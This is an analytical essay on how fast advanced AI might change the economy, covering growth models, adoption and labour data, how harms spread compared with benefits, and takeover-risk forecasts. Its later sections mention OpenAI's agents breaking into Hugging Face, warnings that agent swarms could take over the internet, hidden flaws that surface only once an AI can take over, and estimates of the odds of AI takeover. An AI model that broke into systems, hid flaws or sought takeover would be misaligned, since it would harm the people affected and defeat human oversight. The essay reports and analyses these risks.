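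Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if machines could do certain tasks infinitely well and everything else stayed the same. Their formula is:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here *s* is the share of costs spent on those tasks beforehand. σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and a value below one again means there is a ceiling. The table gives that ceiling for software, which is about 2 per cent of the American economy, and for cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at about a third. The last column applies their formula to research, assuming, as Forethought does, that thinking makes up 70 per cent of it.

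| Elasticity | Output with unlimited software | Output with unlimited cognitive work | Research input with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 37 times |
| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, which implies that infinitely good AI in every office job would make the economy only a fifth larger. The formula leaves out one large gain because it assumes that the accountants and programmers AI replaces don't move to other work. If they all did, and were as productive there, output could rise by up to half as much again.

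The last column shows where MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with the economists. They allow for physical equipment by using an elasticity of exactly one, so more thinking always helps. Progress at ten times today's pace needs about 21.5 times today's research input, and unlimited thinking can provide that only if the elasticity is above roughly 0.72. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Manufacturing is a doubtful guide to research, but the estimate is so close to the threshold that we can neither be confident that thinking alone will deliver a century of progress in a decade nor rule it out.

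Charles Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the large gains from AI but may speed up the dangers, because damage to a single link can cause very large losses. AI that excels only at software would add a per cent or two to output, but a malicious user could do substantial harm with the same AI by hacking the financial system.

### Automating ordinary work

Even unlimited reasoning would bring limited benefit, because everything else needed would stay scarce. The limit is higher if AI can also do other kinds of work, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI expect most of the benefit to come from that other work.

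American labour productivity has grown by about 1.9 per cent a year since 1988, and they attribute only 0.4 points of that, about a fifth, to spending on research and development. Investment in more equipment explains about half, and much of the rest comes from better management, practice and the spread of know-how. The United States also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They argue that if AI can replace labour, most of its value will therefore come from work outside research.

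The accounting probably understates research's contribution to growth. When a factory buys a better machine, the statistics count much of the gain as investment, even though someone had to invent the machine first. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that research may have larger side benefits than the data show, but they doubt that these benefits could make research the main source of growth.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI won't master research long before it masters other jobs. An occupational survey lists 14 main tasks for medical scientists, and they judge that abstract reasoning is enough for only 6 of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. An AI that could do all of this could do most ordinary jobs too, so they expect waves of automation across the economy before any great acceleration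 in science.

Some of those judgements now look too strict. They list planning a study as beyond abstract reasoning, but agents have become much better at long projects since 2025. AI has also produced first-rate mathematics while human drivers still move most freight, which counts against the order they expected for subjects where the work is nearly all reasoning. It weakens their point about medicine much less, because somebody still has to prepare the tissue.

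Physical work would also require robots. Forethought estimates that a good humanoid robot costs about $100,000 and could work five times the hours of an employee on $50,000 a year, because it needs no sleep or holidays. It would do $250,000 worth of work a year and, after perhaps $25,000 in running costs, pay for itself in under six months. Owners who reinvested the earnings could double the number of robots about twice a year. The return would shrink as more robots drove down the price of their work. In 2025, Forethought still compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

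The time needed to build factories limits growth to a slower pace. Suppose an automated factory takes two years to produce another like it, and three-quarters of the factories are doing so at any time. The stock then grows by about 32 per cent a year, doubling every two and a half years. Because human labour no longer limits this growth, it can continue until land, energy or materials run short.

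This route requires AI that is cheap and can do a wide range of tasks, including physical work. It also requires companies to use AI almost everywhere and governments to let them. AI doesn't have to reason better than a competent employee, so the route doesn't depend on a discontinuity or an intelligence explosion. Erdil and Barnett expect AI's range of tasks to widen step by step as computing power grows, over several years or even decades. Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) gives a median estimate of about twenty years until AI can do all remote work.

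### From one per cent to infinity

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from barely measurable to infinite. The economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast is at the low end. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he expects AI to add a total of 0.93 to 1.16 per cent to American output over ten years, or up to 1.56 per cent with a large investment boom.

Acemoglu estimates the total gain by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the labour it saves on them and by labour's share of costs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same method but assumes that AI keeps improving. Acemoglu took the labour saving from early studies of call centres and writing tasks, where AI raised productivity by an average of 27 per cent. In the newer paper's experiments, each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed for a task by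 a further 8 per cent. If that continues, the paper projects an average productivity gain of 175 per cent on the affected tasks and a total gain of 20 per cent over the decade. It also counts every task that AI could affect, whereas Acemoglu thinks AI can't yet do many of them reliably. Most of the gap between the one per cent and 20 per cent estimates therefore comes from different assumptions about whether AI will keep improving and how much of its ability companies can use.

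Neither estimate accounts for AI speeding up research or taking over new kinds of work, but Jones and Tonetti's model includes both. If machines improve across the economy as fast as they have in the past, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

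That exception matters more than anything else in the model. If people must always do 5 per cent of tasks, such as sitting with a confused dementia patient at night, unlimited automation of the other 95 per cent multiplies output by about 3.6. Growth then falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people themselves improve. Faster machines would bring the 3.6-fold gain sooner but wouldn't make it larger.

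The numbers are rough because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT to identify which tasks American industries had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people, but the estimate falls to 0.1 points if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported.

| Forecast | Growth | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 0.1 points a year extra for ten years | AI saves a modest amount of labour on a small share of tasks |
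| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | About 1.8 points a year extra for ten years | Savings grow with each generation of models |
| Jones and Tonetti, past pace | 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 | Tasks that need people disappear slowly |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | Nearly 10 per cent a year by 2040 | The whole economy automates as computing did |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30 per cent a year by 2040 | Automation comes earlier still |

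The last row is from Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti. Many models predict growth of that kind once AI can do every task. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* puts it at 20 per cent a year or more, and notes that most economists who study AI don't consider self-improvement.

Economists forecast fairly ordinary growth even when asked to assume very capable AI. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was 2.5 per cent annual growth. The economists then considered a scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms every software engineer, runs companies as well as a good chief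 executive and controls robots that do nearly all household and factory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave this a 14 per cent chance and expected it to bring 3.5 per cent annual growth by 2050, with an 80 per cent range from 1 to 7. They cited slow adoption, ageing populations and the years it takes to build power stations.

If robots did nearly all factory work, growth of 3.5 per cent would mean that something else was strongly limiting it. No rich country has sustained double-digit growth, but precedent is a weak guide to that scenario because no rich country has had such robots. The survey's more useful finding is that long-run forecasts differed mainly because people disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

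Output is also a poor measure of some benefits. A cheap pill that prevented heart disease might lower national income at first, because hospitals would treat fewer patients. Conversable Economist suggests that several extra decades of healthy life could matter more to people than AI's whole effect on growth. In slides for a 2026 talk, Jones expects AI to change the world far more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did in its first thirty years. He says the final effects wouldn't be small just because they took thirty years instead of five.

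### Smith's unchanged world

In 2026 Noah Smith tried to explain on Noahpinion why machines that are in many ways smarter than people have changed daily life so little. AI had just disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, but people still drove to work, sat at a computer and collected a pay cheque. Long-distance trucking employed slightly more people than a decade earlier, and productivity growth was decent but not exceptional.

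One explanation is bottlenecks, such as regulation and slow organisational change. Another is that intelligence has diminishing returns. The AI researcher François Chollet compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder, which stops being useful once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. On this view, people are already fairly close to the limit in many tasks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly expect AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at predicting elections, because most of the remaining error is chance.

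Such a limit can arise in chaotic systems. If a small error in measuring today's weather doubles every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend a reliable forecast by only ten days. A better mind could make full use of the measurements, but it couldn't stop the error from doubling.

Both explanations predict the quiet that Smith describes, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them. If bottlenecks are responsible, large gains should follow as institutions adapt, even if AI stopped improving. If instead intelligence has run into diminishing returns, smarter models will keep disappointing people outside fields like mathematics. Electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy, so a few quiet years are weak evidence for diminishing returns.

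Smith thinks AI could bring huge gains even if Chollet is right, because companies can build more of it, which they can't do with people. It might also control things too complicated for any human theory. Language models, for example, produce fluent speech although linguists never found simple laws behind it. So far language is the main example, and nobody knows whether turbulence or economies have similar usable patterns.

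Smith's most practical example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chip-making machines. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Rivals can't copy the process because nobody knows all of it, even at Zeiss, where many employees each have their own small tricks. A refinery trying to catch up with Chinese producers of rare earths has the same difficulty. Smith imagines it recording everything its workers and machines do, so that AI can suggest hundreds of small improvements and learn from the ones that fail. This would take patience and a great deal of data, but no more insight than a good engineer has. The refinery would still have to install the sensors, persuade its workers to wear them and test the suggestions one batch at a time.

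## How fast new abilities come into use

Smith's refinery could take years to benefit from an AI that already existed. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, that most important uses of AI will face similar delays. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if progress in AI methods becomes arbitrarily fast. If they are right, the consequences of a sudden leap in capability would still be gradual.

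### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to its effects on society into stages. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that give AI new abilities | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
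| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor | Products have to work reliably outside the laboratory |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Users have to change their habits and learn the risks |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change | Extreme personalisation | Many people have to change together |

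The early stages also depend on the later ones, because developers learn from what goes wrong in use. *Lab vs. Life* (2025), an analysis of the essay, compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better at chess than any person after three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars have taken about twenty years, because each round of learning requires field trials, and a company can't safely put a thousand cars on the road before it has seen how ten behave.

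If the four stages took 2, 3, 5 and 10 years, to use invented numbers, an AI that invented the next method instantly would cut the total from 20 years to 18. If it also halved the other three stages, perhaps by writing the product's code and training the staff, the total would fall to 9. The argument therefore requires both that the later stages are slow today and that better AI can't speed them up much. Narayanan and Kapoor believe it can't, because they think the limits lie in customers, workplaces and laws, which an AI can't change by improving its own design.

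Safety is one limit on how fast new abilities come into use. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about fifty uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution makes sense. It seemed highly accurate in the company's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent accuracy in testing came from cases that doctors had already recognized.

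The other limit is how quickly organisations can change. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station in 1882, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and supervised people. They had to work out most of these changes by experiment.

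The parallel with AI is imperfect because a factory owner had to pay for a new building, often while the old one still worked, whereas an office can use AI on the computers it already has. The office avoids that large cost, but it still has to work out a new way of dividing up the work.

### Where Narayanan and Kapoor give ground

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not predicting that AI progress will stall, so their argument doesn't depend on whether a new model is a disappointment or a breakthrough. They also insist that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but almost a year after ChatGPT got reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users were using one on any given day.

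In a footnote, they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. That is hard to reconcile with an argument that is supposed to hold despite any speed-up in methods.

Narayanan and Kapoor explained the limits of their claim two months later, in a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has automated research producing superintelligence within a few years. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and cheaper. Both sides agreed that AI will spread gradually until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, because they think such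 a system would have to learn from long use in the world. Their forecast therefore depends on how fast capability advances, at least near the level of strong AGI. Both sides also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, this proved wrong about a year after the statement.

The *AI 2027* team had already criticised the original essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones determine how quickly AI comes into use. A hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot immediately, without seeking approval. The paper cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the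 share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The 76 per cent figure is for "clinical decisions", which can include checking a dose, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to. Neither measures how often a doctor did anything differently because of the answer.

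A slow spread would not make AI's effects ordinary. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens writes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that AI may still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

### Many users, few hours

The US Census Bureau runs one of the most useful surveys of business adoption of AI. Every two weeks it questions 200,000 businesses out of a pool of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

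*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 per cent of firms in September 2023 had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, rising to about 10 per cent by late 2025. The US Census Bureau then broadened the question to cover AI in any business function, and that change alone raised the figure to about 18 per cent. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows 24.6 per cent by early October 2026, though the bureau had reworded the question again by then. Health care was slightly above the average, at 27.6 per cent. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison finds 40.7 per cent.

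Other surveys give much higher numbers. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of their firms were actively using AI. The samples and questions differ, and the Census figure counts a two-person shop the same as a bank.

Many people use AI, but they spend little time with it. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but their use averaged 1.5 hours a week, about 4 per cent of a forty-hour week. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study with a similar finding for August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. It estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, so an hour with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it.

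At that rate, using AI for 4 per cent of working time raises productivity by about 1 per cent. To gain 10 per cent, people would have to use it for 40 per cent of their time, or become three and a half times as productive during the hours when they already use it.

Hours are an imperfect measure, though. They miss the work agents do unattended, and they don't show how much a service matters. The AI Futures Project points out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. But nine in ten of the executives also reported that AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firms in the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or less than half a per cent a year.

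Some of the extra output may also be worth nothing to society. Narayanan and Kapoor give legal services as an example. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file ten times as many documents, the lawyers are more productive, but the court is no closer to a verdict.

### The missing office workers

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the latest round, from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 per cent reported no change, 2.3 per cent an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease. Tabarrok reports almost the same answers from two years earlier. In that earlier round, about 5 per cent of firms were using AI, yet 5.4 per cent said it had changed their employment, so either some firms answered carelessly or the bureau's narrower question about AI use missed some of it.

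A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US suggested a larger effect. The two groups compared white-collar employment with its growth path from 2005 to 2019. The United States has about 31.9 million of these jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have on that path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", rather than losing jobs they had.

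AI is only one possible cause of the decline. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, though they make a stronger claim about AI in the subtitle, which begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers" on the Burning Glass Institute's site. The timing makes it less likely that AI started the decline, since fewer than one in twenty businesses were using it to produce anything in 2023, but AI could have prolonged it.

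Comparing industries gives better evidence of AI's role. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while it barely changed across the whole economy. But some of the industries that use AI most, such as software, also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic, so they had more hiring to cut back afterwards.

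This shortfall is compatible with what the firms told the Census Bureau. It amounts to about 4.5 per cent of white-collar jobs, or one person in an office of twenty-two. A manager who didn't replace someone who left in 2024 might not see that as an effect of AI.

AI may affect wages before it affects employment. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people asked Claude to do. In the occupations that used AI most, real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The fall was largest for service workers and absent for top earners, which is odd for a technology that spread first through well-paid office work. Low wages rose during the pandemic, and the fading of that rise could explain some of this pattern.

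### Taxis, acne cream and office work

Averages don't show the different reasons for delay. Waymo's driverless taxis now give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). But on 11 November California barred them from freeways, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time in 2026.

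Waymo's good average safety record didn't protect it, because other cars running the same software might repeat one car's strange mistake. Greater ability wouldn't entirely remove the delay, because ruling out rare harms takes a long time. American driving causes a little over one death per 100 million miles. Even a perfect driver would need to cover roughly 250 million miles without a death before anyone could conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no deadlier than people. After a major change to the software, the count might have to start again.

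Utah is allowing an AI to prescribe with less physician review as it treats more patients. In October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of skin-applied treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Another company's AI could already renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines in the state.

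A busy service could reach its 500th patient within weeks, so regulation doesn't have to take decades. But 500 patients are too few to reveal a rare danger. If a treatment seriously harms one person in a thousand, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the 500 will be harmed. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but it would be too risky for a drug that can stop the heart. The same staged approach would need far more patients for such a drug, and regulators would have good reason to go slowly.

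In the third case, no regulator was involved and the users were very keen. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). No model met the standard it expects of its staff on any of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

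The models also ranked their own output above better human work. This weakness matters most for adoption because a firm can't rely on the model to check itself. Someone who can do the task still has to read the result and may have to redo it. This checking is the only one of the three delays that a leap in ability would remove immediately.

### A billion users and falling prices

The case for a fast spread starts with the number of users. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years sooner than Instagram or Netflix, and *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor call the comparison misleading because Instagram is little use until your friends join, and Netflix required a subscription. They add that ChatGPT apparently needed another year to get from 100 to 200 million users, after the curious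 had all tried it. But that slowdown didn't last, and more than a billion people now use AI of some kind.

Prices are falling even faster than use is rising. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. Some drops are much larger. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than eighteen months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

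Cutting the price of AI increases adoption less if a person has to check its work. If the AI costs $2 per task and checking costs $40, a 13-fold cut in the AI's price lowers the total from $42 to $40.15. Without checking, the same cut lowers the total from $2 to $0.15. Falling prices therefore increase adoption most among people who can accept frequent errors.

*Lab vs. Life* suggests two other ways in which AI might break the historical pattern. It may be flexible enough to fit into existing jobs without employers having to redesign the workplace first. Or a few start-ups and lightly regulated countries could adopt it early and take business from everyone else, much as Uber took business from taxi firms. Both are plausible in office work. For now, Epoch AI's test is evidence against the first, and the second depends on customers accepting the early adopters' mistakes.

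### Uses that need nobody's permission

AI companies are the clearest exception to slow diffusion, since they use their own models immediately. The AI Futures Project expects governments and armed forces to be early users too, and says its thesis is mostly about these three groups. If an intelligence explosion happens inside an AI company, how long the average firm takes to change its workflow doesn't matter much.

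Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers are another exception. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) says that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their relative optimism about misuse is based instead on the balance between attack and defence, and on society's ability to withstand harm. So a reader can accept their account of slow economic change and still expect AI-assisted crime to grow quickly.

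Attackers' use of AI agents grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using them (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. They used existing methods, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

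Figures from Japan point the same way. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026) reported that the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first sixteen days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, an increase to at least eight times the daily rate. AI is suspected of playing a part in many of these cases, but reports don't match attacks one to one, and a single flaw in widely used software can produce many reports.

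Unreliability delays useful products but hardly hinders attackers. No hospital would buy a diagnostic tool that failed 9,999 times out of 10,000, at any price. But if an automated break-in costs 10 cents to try and works once in 10,000 attempts, each success costs $1,000 on average, and a 13-fold fall in price would cut that to about $77.

### Do harms spread faster than benefits?

Some of the risk and benefit cases for advanced AI depend on a sudden leap in capability. Whether a case does depends more on whose cooperation the use requires and whether it can tolerate failure than on whether the use is harmful or beneficial.

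| Use of AI | Whose cooperation it needs | Can it succeed if most attempts fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into badly defended computers | Nobody's | Yes |
| Searching for a mathematical proof | Nobody's | Yes, because a computer can check each attempt |
| Making a dangerous pathogen | Suppliers of materials and equipment | Only with time, because each attempt is slow |
| Prescribing medicine | Regulators, doctors and patients | No |
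| Driving a taxi on a freeway | Regulators and passengers | No |

Mathematicians benefited from AI about as quickly as criminals did, for much the same reasons. But a would-be bioterrorist still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and so faces delays similar to a drug company's.

Other harms, including gradual disempowerment, can't arrive before the benefits because both result from the same adoption of AI. For example, a firm that uses AI to do its junior staff's work gets the savings in the same year it stops hiring them.

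Defenders in computer security can also use AI, and they have some advantages. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Although anyone could download these tools, they mainly strengthened defence, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. In the early years of the internet, though, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk this time.

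Those organisations are slow to adopt anything, including security measures. An AI may find a flaw in minutes, but a hospital that wants to fix it has to find the affected machine, test the update and choose a night when the ward can manage without the machine. Britain's security centre judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen that autumn. Most of the victims could have been protected by a defence that had existed for years but that they hadn't yet adopted.

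## How speed changes the warning time, the odds and the policies

Victims of those attacks could install the missing defence afterwards. Safety usually improves because people find out why something failed and fix it before the next failure. A faster transition to advanced AI leaves time for fewer fixes, so it can increase the danger even where the argument for risk doesn't depend on speed.

### Rounds of repair

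Warning time is the period between the first serious signs of a problem and the point when people can no longer fix it. If it takes six months to notice, study and repair a failure, there is time for twenty such rounds in a ten-year transition and two in a one-year transition.

In practice the gap is likely to be wider, because the first signs of a problem may not appear on the first day. If they appear halfway through, people have ten rounds left in the slow transition and one in the fast one. Six months of argument about whether the problem is real would then leave nine rounds in the slow transition and none in the fast one.

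More rounds help much more with some problems than with others. Suppose AI systems start with 40 dangerous flaws, and each round removes a fifth of those that remain. About 26 are left after two rounds, and probably one or none after twenty. But if two of the flaws stay hidden until a system is strong enough to take over, as in Yudkowsky's argument about the first attempt, those two could remain after all twenty rounds. Extra time helps with hidden flaws only if people use it to develop ways of finding them.

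AI might also speed up the repairs. To fit twenty rounds into one year, each would have to take about eighteen days. An AI could perhaps trace a fault and retrain a model that quickly, but companies and governments also have to agree on what to change. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR published an investigation on 26 August. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the break-in as one of two reasons for slowing down and committed Anthropic to letting in outside evaluators. Anthropic announced its first, experimental speed limit on 30 November. It therefore took one company three months to get from a published investigation to some voluntary first steps. Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, which leaves time for one or two rounds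 if each takes six months.

The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. An intelligence explosion would shorten the period just before those levels, when an extra year, if he is right, is worth more than one gained much earlier.

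### How far the odds depend on speed

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent if there is an intelligence explosion and 10 per cent if there isn't. Someone who gives an explosion a 20 per cent chance should put the total risk at 14 per cent, of which 6 percentage points come from the explosion (0.2 × 30) and 8 from a gradual transition (0.8 × 10). Someone who gives it a 50 per cent chance should put the total at 20 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other invented numbers.

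| Risk with an explosion | Risk without one | Total if an explosion has a 20% chance | Total if it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 10% | 26% | 50% |

In the first row, a large disagreement about speed changes the total by only six points. Even someone who thought an explosion impossible would still see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, far more than anyone would accept when boarding an aeroplane. Speed matters more to people who think that only an explosion is dangerous, as in the second row, where the total rises two and a half times. Speed makes no difference in the third row, which resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's view, though their estimate of the risk is far higher.

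The disagreement has a bigger effect on what to do first. We can compare two policies using the numbers in the first row. One always turns an explosion into a gradual transition. The other halves the risk in a gradual transition, from 10 to 5 per cent, but does nothing in an explosion. For the person who gives an explosion a 20 per cent chance, the policies are equally good, because each cuts the total risk from 14 to 10 per cent. For the person at 50 per cent, preventing the explosion cuts the total from 20 to 10 per cent, while the other policy cuts it only to 17.5. The two could therefore agree that the danger is serious and still spend a limited budget differently.

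### Forecasts from November 2026

Erdil puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent and Kokotajlo puts it at over 50 per cent, so they are about as far apart as the two people in the example. In the discussion, Erdil told Patel that a software-only explosion was maybe 10 to 20 per cent likely over the next three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

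They agreed that the situation calls for a sensible plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty. But Kokotajlo expects people to lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. His reason appears to be the one in the episode's subtitle, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake". They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and whether the fairly good behaviour of today's models is much evidence about that. This disagreement concerns the first two columns of the table, so their estimates of the total risk could differ by far more than six points.

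Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, if development does not slow, in an interview with Patel in mid-November. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sums up the message as a 50 per cent chance of a disastrous end if companies go as fast as they can.

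Christiano's one-in-three forecast isn't directly comparable with the other two because it covers one year instead of about two and assumes that nobody slows down. It is compatible with a smooth rise in capability, but fits less well with his 2018 expectation that weaker AI would transform the world first. World output isn't growing nearly fast enough to double in four years, so superintelligence in 2027 would probably count as a fast takeoff by his test, unless the economy took several more years to respond.

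### Why people disagree

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studies disagreements about AI risk among guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. The researchers used a group of language models to break down each guest's argument into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. On existential risk, they found 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. They compared optimists with pessimists in 9,182 pairings, and the conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of them. The figure was 37 per cent for AI's effect on jobs and 26 per cent for its effect on human relationships.

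The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree on what AI can do today, and both treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects gradual development, with many chances to repair failures. He thinks countermeasures will keep up, much as spam filters did, and breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy holds that an existential mistake leaves no second chance.

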